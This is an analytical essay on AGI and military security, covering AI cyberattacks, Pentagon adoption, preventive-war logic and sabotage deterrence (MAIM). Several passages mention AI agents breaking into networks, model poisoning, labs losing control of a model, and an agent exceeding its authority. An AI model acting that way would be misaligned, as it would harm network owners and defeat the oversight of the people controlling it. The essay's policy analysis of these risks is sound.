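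The value of that success rate depends on the attacker's aim. A spy who could try ten times, with a 30 percent chance each time, would have a 97 percent chance of getting in at least once. An attacker who had to break into ten networks at once, with one try at each, would succeed about six times in a million. Disarming a country is much more like the second task. But better models would improve those odds quickly. With a 95 percent chance per network, the attacker would break into all ten about 60 percent of the time.

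A test on a simulated range, a practice network built for the purpose, can't show that the same attack would work on an enemy's network either, since the attacker may not know its layout and alert staff could disconnect machines and change passwords. It also can't show how long the damage would last. A military that restored its systems in two days might lose a battle but would still have its missiles.

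AI agents have also broken into real companies' networks, including Hugging Face's. None of the known targets was a military command system.

Isolating computers from outside networks is a good defense but not a perfect one. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers were not connected to the internet. It probably got in on removable drives. However, Stuxnet took years to prepare and only delayed Iran's program. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems much more rigorously, but submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders, so they can't be isolated completely.

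Mallaby rejects the idea that reaching the frontier first wins the race, yet he makes the boldest claim about Mythos. He says the model could "render all of the internet unstable" if it got loose, which goes well beyond what three successes in ten attempts can show. But he worries mainly about criminals, because he expects a Chinese company to release an equally capable model that anyone can download. He thinks a stronger China might even be stabilizing, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them.

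AGI would also help defenders find and patch security holes. If both sides had it, Fearon isn't sure who would gain. He suggests that each might become less willing to start a war, because neither could be confident that its own systems were free of enemy code. The danger arises if only one country can secure its own networks while disabling the enemy's. He doesn't know whether that is realistic, but thinks it could greatly strengthen that country's conventional forces for a while. The enemy would still have its nuclear weapons, but it might lose a fight over somewhere like Taiwan before it had repaired its networks.

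## Does attention to AGI slow the fielding of existing AI?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn warn that enthusiasm for AGI could become one more reason militaries adopt AI slowly. In "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), they argue that the United States should treat its AI competition with China as a marathon, because it is more likely to last a generation than a few years. A country that sprints toward AGI could build "the world's fanciest models" and still fall behind countries that make better use of ordinary ones.

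Horowitz and Kahn rely partly on doubts about AGI timing and partly on how earlier inventions paid off. Nicolaus Otto developed his combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that owed its position to better production rather than better engines. Companies in many countries eventually succeeded in the car industry. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to follow the same course, with no point at which one winner takes everything.

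### China's AI Plus initiative

Horowitz and Kahn think Beijing's approach is closer to a marathon. China's AI Plus initiative aims for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. The State Council's August 2025 guideline called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption in priority areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), China may already be years ahead in deploying AI across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

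Targets don't show how much AI is used, though. A hospital could install an AI agent to meet the target and hardly use it, just as many American firms that report using AI do little with it. China's lead in robots is better established, but excitement about AGI can't explain how the United States fell behind. China has installed more industrial robots than any other country every year since 2013, nine years before ChatGPT.

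China is also investing in AGI, as Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge. If it can pursue AGI and field existing AI at the same time, its example may show that adoption is valuable, but not that work on AGI slows it.

### What Horowitz and Kahn want instead

They propose a large program to teach government employees to use AI, both general tools and ones made for particular jobs. The training would cover automation bias, the tendency to overestimate a machine's accuracy, which probably contributed to the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. Agencies could start cheaply, because OpenAI and Anthropic were offering the government their models at almost no cost.

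Hardware, computing power and data systems would cost much more. Horowitz and Kahn blame the government's backlog on decades of separate databases and slow procedures, and they expect that clearing it will take billions of dollars in procurement over a few years, especially for the Pentagon. They also want Washington to expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers outside the big companies access to computing power and data.

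Government adoption of AI could show private firms how to fit it into a large bureaucracy. Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilots never reach production. The common causes they give for failed pilots, software that is hard to integrate or doesn't suit the problem, have little to do with AGI.

The skeptics don't ask officials to stop thinking about AGI. They also concede that some of the best policies for today's AI would bring more advanced systems sooner, such as the research funding in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and investment in electricity supply. A new power station is as useful to a data center training a future model as to one answering a supply clerk's questions. Attention to AGI can therefore slow the fielding of existing AI only where the two compete for the same scarce resource.

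| Resource | What a conflict would look like | Why there might be little conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress moves funds from fielding to an AGI project | Private companies pay to train the largest models |
| Senior attention | Decisions about current systems wait while leaders discuss AGI | Both raise many of the same questions about data, trust and control |
| Computing power | Military users wait because chips are busy training a bigger model | Many of the same chips can later run the finished model |
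| Skilled staff | Evaluators leave current systems to study hypothetical ones | People who test today's models learn how to test stronger ones |
| Political capital | Lawmakers fight for an AGI bill and give up on procurement reform | One defense act can include both |

Horowitz and Kahn don't name a program that lost money or staff, or waited longer for a decision, because officials were pursuing AGI. Their essay is more convincing as a warning about what could happen than as an explanation of why the Pentagon is slow to field existing AI.

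### Where the money goes

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mostly for uncrewed aircraft. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's job is to develop and field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Senator Joni Ernst said at a May 2026 hearing that the group's funding would grow from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

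The $55 billion request would increase funding more than 240-fold in one year. It is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and it would pay for uncrewed weapons rather than AGI. Because it is only a request, it is better evidence of what Pentagon leaders want than of what they will be able to spend.

Spending on AGI is harder to measure because the term is vague. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI might count as AGI spending, but they were for prototypes the Pentagon could use. Their combined ceiling of $800 million is less than 2 percent of the 2027 request for autonomous warfare.

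Congress has not focused much on AGI in its lawmaking either. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik and colleagues, and many were meant to speed up adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left out AGI, which CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the plan still favored frontier AI and gave companies that expect AGI soon many of the things they wanted. That is a fair point about the plan's priorities, but cheaper electricity and faster permits also help those companies serve their current customers.

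### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The committee that Congress created in section 1535 of the 2026 act offers a more direct test, because preparing for AGI is part of its job. The act left the word "general" out of the committee's name, making it broader than the name in Senator Rounds's bill. It gave the defense secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs. The text in AGORA lists eleven other officials by post, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief. Their duties are to:

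- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modeled on the brain;
- assess what adversaries might do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defenses;
- work out how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect commanders, and how people could override it;
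- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure required and set measurable goals.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary has to report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of that year.

Congress demands a modest amount of time from the committee's members, though they are busy and the task is large. Suppose the committee met four times before its report, and each meeting took every member a full working day, including preparation. The 13 named officials would spend 52 working days on it in total, or about a fifth of one person's working year. Their staffs would spend longer, and Basumallik and colleagues note that the act provides no dedicated staff or budget, so the work has to draw on existing resources. Some of this work would help with current systems, since a commander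 already needs to know how to override a general-purpose model.

In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that nobody knows whether AI will progress rapidly or slowly and that the Pentagon should prepare for a variety of possibilities (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He suggested that the committee study whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, how China might sabotage American AI development, and how the United States could detect advanced AI in secret data centers. He also requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

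Answering Banks's questions would require intelligence analysts who understand frontier models, and such analysts are scarce. Some of them might have less time to study the AI that China's military uses today. But Banks also asked about the abilities of China's leading AI developers, which would matter to the Pentagon even if AGI never arrived.

As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee. It could have done so quietly, because the act doesn't require an announcement. They worry that its senior members will delegate the work to less powerful subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult decisions. Horowitz and Kahn instead fear that AGI will get too much attention. A committee that rarely meets would do little to slow the fielding of existing AI or to prepare the Pentagon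 for AGI.

Senior officials also give attention to AGI outside the committee. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sits on the committee because of his post. He also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. However, the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence," so his work there could be about ordinary systems.

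### What else holds up fielding?

In 2026, when attention to AGI was high, the Pentagon sped up its fielding of AI in some respects, which suggests that this attention was not a major cause of delay. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race, but the lead it wanted to extend was in integrating the technology. The strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and called for wider access to data, more computing power and faster hiring, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. Apart from the emphasis on speed, this is close to what Horowitz and Kahn had proposed.

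The department then arranged for companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). GenAI.mil spread quickly, and in September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was also trying out AI to speed up contracting, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. In December, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) described the department's next steps toward a command for autonomous weapons.

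This evidence doesn't rule out that attention to AGI slowed the Pentagon, which might have adopted existing AI even faster without the distraction. Talk of AGI may also have helped adoption by persuading officials that AI was too important to leave to a few specialists.

Other causes of delay are much easier to see, such as the vacant posts that Military Times reported in the office for responsible AI. Congress also set slow deadlines in the act, which gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Companies release new frontier models several times a year, so some of those assessments could be out of date when they appear. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was over contract terms rather than AGI, also put at risk a model that Pentagon staff were already using.

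The office that runs much of the Pentagon's AI has also faced questions about its leadership this autumn. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who led the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source said that its program director had left the role and that several other senior jobs were unfilled.

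The office had recently changed its name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office, following an order from President Trump, and was extending the change to its digital systems and headquarters. Stanley promised that its programs would continue uninterrupted, and nobody has shown that the new name caused the vacancies. The renaming is the most visible work that the focus on "super intelligence" has created for the Pentagon so far. The Pentagon would have the same staffing gaps, deadlines and contract disputes even if Washington stopped talking about AGI.

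### Is adoption the best preparation for AGI?

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argues that adopting today's AI helps prepare for stronger AI. If he is right, the choice between planning for AGI and fielding existing systems is partly false. A command that had already cleaned up its data, trained its staff and written contracts that let it switch models could install a much better model faster than one that had waited for AGI and still had to do that work. Network defenders who use current models to find and fix security holes would also leave fewer for a stronger model to exploit.

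This argument gives Horowitz and Kahn's program a second justification that should appeal to people who expect AGI soon. But it depends on how much of the experience carries over. Clean data will be useful with any model, but habits of trust may not be, because an analyst who has learned to catch invented facts isn't necessarily ready for an agent that gets its facts right but exceeds its authority. The Pentagon also wouldn't learn from everyday use how to find a secret Chinese data center or what to do if an American company lost control of a model. Those jobs require separate planning, and Banks's letter covers some of them.

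Planning of that kind can be worthwhile even if AGI is unlikely. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it. A planner therefore has to choose a probability and see how much the case for planning depends on it. Suppose preparation costs $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in total, and is useful only if AGI arrives in that time. If the chance of AGI is 5 percent, the plan breaks even if it would prevent $5 billion in damage when AGI arrives, about half of what the NotPetya malware did in 2017. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it would have to prevent $250 billion.

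Someone who shares Lindsay's view that the chance is approximately zero could therefore reject even a cheap plan, depending on how close to zero they mean. The plan also has to prevent damage, which a report that nobody reads would not do. A $50 billion crash program to build AGI would need a benefit of $1 trillion to break even at the same 5 percent chance, and it would compete with existing AI for chips, engineers and money in a way that a small planning staff would not.

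## Could belief in imminent AGI lead to war?

A crash program to build AGI could also provoke a frightened rival to attack before the program succeeds. This would be preventive action, which is sabotage or an attack intended to stop another country from becoming stronger later. A preemptive strike, by contrast, is launched against an enemy who is about to attack. A government can fear AGI whether or not anyone is close to building it, so war could happen even if the skeptics are right about the technology.

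### Why a promise may not be enough

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence, is best known for his work on why states go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Two rational governments should therefore prefer a deal that reflects their strength to a fight that harms them both. He finds two convincing reasons why they might not reach a deal.

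The first is that states have private information and reasons to hide it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how strong the Japanese army was. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. A country whose AI could break into enemy networks would have the same difficulty, since a demonstration would show the enemy which vulnerabilities to fix.

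The second reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its rival generous terms. But the rival knows that the growing state could abandon those terms in a few years and demand more, with no world government to stop it. The rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon thinks such motives have been common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

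In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 10, with 1 in the present and 9 in the future. One state is building AGI and the other is falling behind. If the weakening state fights now, it gets half of everything but loses 1 in the fighting, which leaves it with 4. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole of the present, worth 1. It will then get a tenth of the future if the rival's AGI proves decisive and half if not. If the weakening state believes the chance of a decisive AGI is *q*, peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × (0.1*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)), or 5.5 − 3.6*q*. War looks better once *q* exceeds about 42 percent.

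| Believed chance of a decisive AGI | Most that peace is worth | If war costs 1 (worth 4) | If war costs 3 (worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | Peace possible | Peace possible |
| 30% | 4.4 | Peace possible | Peace possible |
| 50% | 3.7 | War | Peace possible |
| 90% | 2.3 | War | Peace possible |
| 100% | 1.9 | War | War |

If the rival also lost 1 in the war, each state would end up with 4. An even split of everything would give each of them 5, so both would prefer it. They can't get it because the rival can't prove that it would still share equally once AGI had made it far stronger.

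The result depends on what the weakening state's leaders believe, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose the real chance of a decisive AGI is 5 percent but they think it is 60 percent. They will choose a war worth 4 over a peace that could have been worth about 5.3. If the real chance is 60 percent but they think it is 5 percent, they will keep the peace and probably regret it.

Imminence matters too, because if AGI were much further away, more of the total value would come before it arrived. With 5 in the present and 5 in the future, peace could be worth as much as 5.5 even to a state that was certain AGI would be decisive, so a large enough concession now could always prevent the war. The political scientist Robert Powell similarly concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power make such bargains fail. Timing skeptics and impact skeptics can therefore each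 weaken the case for war.

The losses from war matter at least as much. In the illustration, no belief about AGI justifies a war with losses above 3.1, and the losses from a nuclear war would be far higher. But a leader might hope to get the same benefit with smaller losses through covert sabotage. Suppose sabotage brings losses of only 0.1 and has an even chance of stopping a decisive AGI. It then looks worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 6 percent. If it also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war with losses of 10, the threshold rises to 33 percent. A government that underestimated the risk of escalation could choose sabotage without ever deciding that it wanted a war.

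### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt was formerly at Google, and Wang had dismissed talk of AGI when he testified to Congress in 2023.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the state might use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. They expect rivals to respond by threatening to sabotage such projects, with anything from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age,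 and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI projects. If it didn't, rivals could escalate from cyberattacks to poisoning models and finally to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American leaders had much better reasons to believe in that weapon than anyone now has to believe in a decisive AGI. The case shows that governments consider preventive attacks but can also decide to live with a stronger rival.

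The critics' first objection is that states can't see a rival's progress well enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A satellite can photograph a data center, but not the training method that makes a model twice as good. This is a serious problem for MAIM because deterrence works best when each side can see what the other is doing. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a state won't start a military program if its rivals can fully observe it and would attack to stop it. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what a state is building. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency into data centers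 for this reason, but a state that believed it was about to win would have little reason to provide it.

The second objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold at which to attack, and setting one is hard because AGI is hard to define. An analyst in Beijing judging GPT-6 Astra by its two ARC-AGI-3 scores could have reported that it was far below human performance or almost level with it, depending on the score used. A precise red line would also be a problem because, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, an opponent would know exactly how far it could safely go.

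Sabotage might also fail or escalate. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. The threat of retaliation in kind might also not deter a country that is behind in AI, because it has less to lose. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook for the opponent's queen. Covert attacks are even harder to deter, because the attacker may expect not to be identified.

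These objections partly conflict. If sabotage can't do much damage, a cautious government is less likely to try it, and the danger of escalation is smaller than it first appears. The worst case is that a government wrongly thinks it has found a cheap and effective attack.

The critics and supporters also disagree about where to put the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mueller notes that a government could instead place them near civilians to make an attacker expect a harsher response. Putting them far from cities makes an attack less deadly but probably more tempting, and putting them near civilians does the reverse.

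### What would leaders have to believe?

Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely if policymakers accept that AGI's military advantages would be limited. They would then have less reason to develop it in secret or at great speed. He expects military AI to destabilize politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how soon and how much it will matter. This is the skeptics' strongest practical argument for speaking up, because if they are right, convincing leaders would remove the motive for preventive war.

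In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the contributors mostly agree that beliefs matter more than the technology itself, but they worry about different beliefs. Mueller says the AI race would cause a war only if leaders became more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. He thinks people discuss the first condition too much and the second too little. Deterrence between great powers usually holds because the damage a war would do is obvious, though desperate governments have started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941.

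Brundage is less confident that deterrence would hold. The nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines, military contacts and theories of deterrence, and he thinks governments may not have that long with AI. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. The false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to a military operation, though the feared threat was much smaller.

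Fearon argues that AGI doesn't justify a preventive attack. But he warns that, on the assumption that AGI could bring godlike powers, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Nobody could safely race to get such powers first, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He also thinks short timelines are more dangerous than long ones because they make panic more likely.

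Kreps nevertheless wants AGI development to move quickly, provided that rivals can follow it through published evaluations, computing use and other signs. She thinks this would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, which worries her most. But faster progress could also make the shift in power more sudden, which could worsen the commitment problem. Her proposal is safer if transparency comes first, though she admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open when its rival isn't.

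Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its benefits or to deny them to others. According to a summary in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they conclude that it could if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone who expects AGI soon therefore faces a dilemma, because persuading governments to prepare for it might also persuade one of them to attack.

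### What does Beijing believe?

The beliefs of the country falling behind matter most. Most estimates put China behind the United States, so convincing Washington that AGI won't be decisive may do little to prevent a Chinese attack. Skeptics would also have to convince China's leaders, who can read what American companies promise their investors. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he concedes that the American government has little influence over this compared with the companies. American beliefs still matter, because Washington could attack a Chinese project that was catching up or try to protect its own monopoly.

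China's public policy seems aimed more at spreading AI widely than at preparing for a single decisive invention, and its AI Plus targets are about adoption. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. They see the proposal as a way for China to obtain technology and slow the leader down while pretending to cooperate. (They note that Claude wrote most of the section describing the plan.) If they are right, Beijing cares a great deal about the American lead but thinks it can catch up without a war.

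Mueller similarly suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, destroying American laboratories would be self-defeating. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Chinese hacking so far fits a strategy of stealing or copying better than preparation for sabotage. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into roughly four of them.

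This evidence is only suggestive. A government that wants to copy a rival's models today might want to destroy them later, if it came to believe copying would be too slow. Theft and sabotage also begin in the same way, so an American company that found Chinese hackers in its training cluster could not tell at first whether they had come to steal the model or poison it. Neither speeches about cooperation nor adoption targets would reveal a secret plan to attack data centers, and military planners prepare for many wars their leaders don't intend to fight.

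### Would it be safer to say less about AGI?

The belief that AGI is imminent could be true even if it makes war more likely, though skeptics sometimes treat that danger as a reason to reject it. If AGI is near and could shift the balance of power, governments will probably notice on their own. Chinese officials can test American models themselves. Not discussing the possibility publicly might delay their fear, but it would also delay hotlines, better security and plans for a crisis. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that governments have often failed to plan for the hardest versions of shocks they could foresee, and then had to improvise.

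Some preparations for AGI reduce fear rather than add to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win or slow the race. For example, backup data centers make sabotage less useful without threatening anyone.

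Shared fear can also produce agreements. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into setting up a hotline, and Fearon notes that they later found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, though either could have supported that without expecting AGI.

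Dodge and Hochberg reply that China would sign an AI treaty and then cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Inspectors would have no distinct weapons to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible. But in the illustration, that policy pushes Beijing toward war if it convinces Chinese leaders that they are about to lose permanently. It also relies on enforcement that Dodge and Hochberg themselves call leaky. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly disguising the destination of servers containing restricted chips.

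Other contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection think some verification is possible. Brundage argues that training the most capable models takes so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors could account for most of the computing power, even if they couldn't check every small model. Vaynman and Volpe don't expect rivals to accept inspections that would expose their military and industrial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would use distinct hardware or other markers to separate military AI from civilian AI. An attacker could still hide a military system in a civilian data center, but members would have more to lose if someone found it.

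None of these agreements would solve the commitment problem, because a state that promised to share power after AGI arrives could still break its promise. They could make war less likely in other ways, for instance by giving a worried government better information about how close its rival was. That would help only if the information were reassuring, since inspectors who found that the rival really was months from a decisive system would give the government its strongest reason yet to attack.

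## What did the reception of GPT-5 change?

Belief in imminent AGI weakened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many people had expected a breakthrough, but few thought the model was one. Within weeks, White House advisers and a former chief executive of Google were telling Washington or Silicon Valley to stop fixating on AGI. Some people had made the same case before the release, so GPT-5 may not explain all of the change.

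### A disappointing launch

Sam Altman had raised expectations himself. In late 2024 he said that AGI might arrive in 2025, and in January of that year he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

The launch on 7 August went badly. AI News' *Sam Altman Says the GPT-5 Haters Got It All Wrong* (2025) describes glitches in the livestream, including charts with obviously wrong numbers. GPT-5's router, the software that sends each question to a suitable model, was also broken. OpenAI had withdrawn an older model, GPT-4o, whose warmth many users liked, and one user wrote that they had lost their "only friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Altman told reporters "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg,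 2025).

The improvement also looked small because OpenAI had already released much of it. Its o1 and o3 models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so regular users compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* points out that GPT-5 wasn't a significantly bigger model, although people had come to expect a bigger model with each new GPT number. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, thought GPT-5 continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years. He attributed the backlash partly to the number 5 and to OpenAI's loose talk of "super-intelligence".

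Around the same time, an interviewer asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term". *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he thought rapid advances were making the term harder to define. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation.

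This was less of a retreat than it looked, because Altman had said much the same in June. "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter," he told a conference, according to AI Magazine (2025), and he predicted at least five more years of progress at the recent rate. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that after the launch he conceded GPT-5 was "still missing something" because it couldn't keep learning once in use. He still expected AI to make breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years.

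### The reaction in Washington

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X two days after GPT-5's release that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in areas such as coding and math.

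The full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, is more qualified than its opening. Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in AI, wrote that the situation "could change", and did not mention GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) refers to a "mea culpa" that he added after Elon Musk replied, but he seems to have been apologizing for the post's length.

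Sacks was right that no company had pulled ahead of the others. But this was a poor test of Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he didn't expect AI to take over AI research until around 2027. It was better evidence against Altman's claim, quoted by Lindsay, that "the takeoff has started". Similar benchmark scores were also not enough to show that AGI was "overhyped", as Sacks claimed, since five companies can all improve quickly at the same time.

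Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague, was less careful when he declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". If "imminent" means within a few months, GPT-5 was decent evidence for his claim, and AGI in 2025 looked very unlikely afterward. But no product released in August 2025 could disprove a forecast of AGI in 2027, let alone 2030.

In September Krishnan said that winning the AI race with China meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring this by how much text the models process, though Axios notes that this would be hard to count for Chinese systems. The goal of market share doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so GPT-5 gave him little reason to adopt or drop it.

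Eric Schmidt seems to have changed his mind more. In April he said that AGI would arrive within three to five years. On 19 August he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that the timing was uncertain and that science had "yet to find a clear path" to surpassing human intelligence. They worried that by fixating on AGI, America would fall behind China, which was busy using the AI it had. The passages quoted in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) describe Chinese farmers competing to improve AI tools for the harvest, while Meta offered some researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million.

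Even so, Schmidt had only become uncertain about a date he had once given confidently. He and Xu still wanted people to adopt new systems as the frontier advanced. His concern about racing also predated GPT-5, since he had warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in March (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
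|---|---|
| March | Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang warn against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence |
| June | Altman says the question of what AGI is mostly doesn't matter |
| 23 July | The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that doesn't mention AGI |
| 30 July | CNAS publishes "Stop Obsessing Over AGI" |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 August | Sacks declares the "Doomer narratives" wrong |
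| 19 August | Schmidt and Xu publish their essay |
| September | Krishnan says the metric is market share |
| 24 November | Lindsay warns that an AI crash could harm security |

The CNAS commentary called AGI an arbitrary term, perhaps relevant to industry insiders, and criticized American policy for lacking evidence-based plans for deploying AI. It appeared eight days before GPT-5, so the release can't have inspired the commentary's argument, though it made the argument more popular. Other pieces followed in September, including Horowitz and Kahn's. Two analysts wrote in *Foreign Policy* that "racing toward a myth is not sound policy", according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025).

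The most ambitious interpretation came from the political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. He had earlier described a "New Washington Consensus" built on four beliefs:

- Competition between the United States and China matters more than anything else.
- AGI is right around the corner.
- Whoever builds it first is likely to win.
- America's big advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

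Farrell argues that the beliefs supported one another. Restricting chip exports cost American companies sales and encouraged China to make its own chips. Those drawbacks would hardly matter if the United States used the time it gained to build an AI that improved itself and kept the country ahead for good. Without AGI, the restrictions no longer seemed worth the drawbacks. Farrell credits Schmidt with doing more than anyone to shape the consensus, and when Schmidt expressed doubt about AGI, Farrell concluded that the consensus was crumbling.

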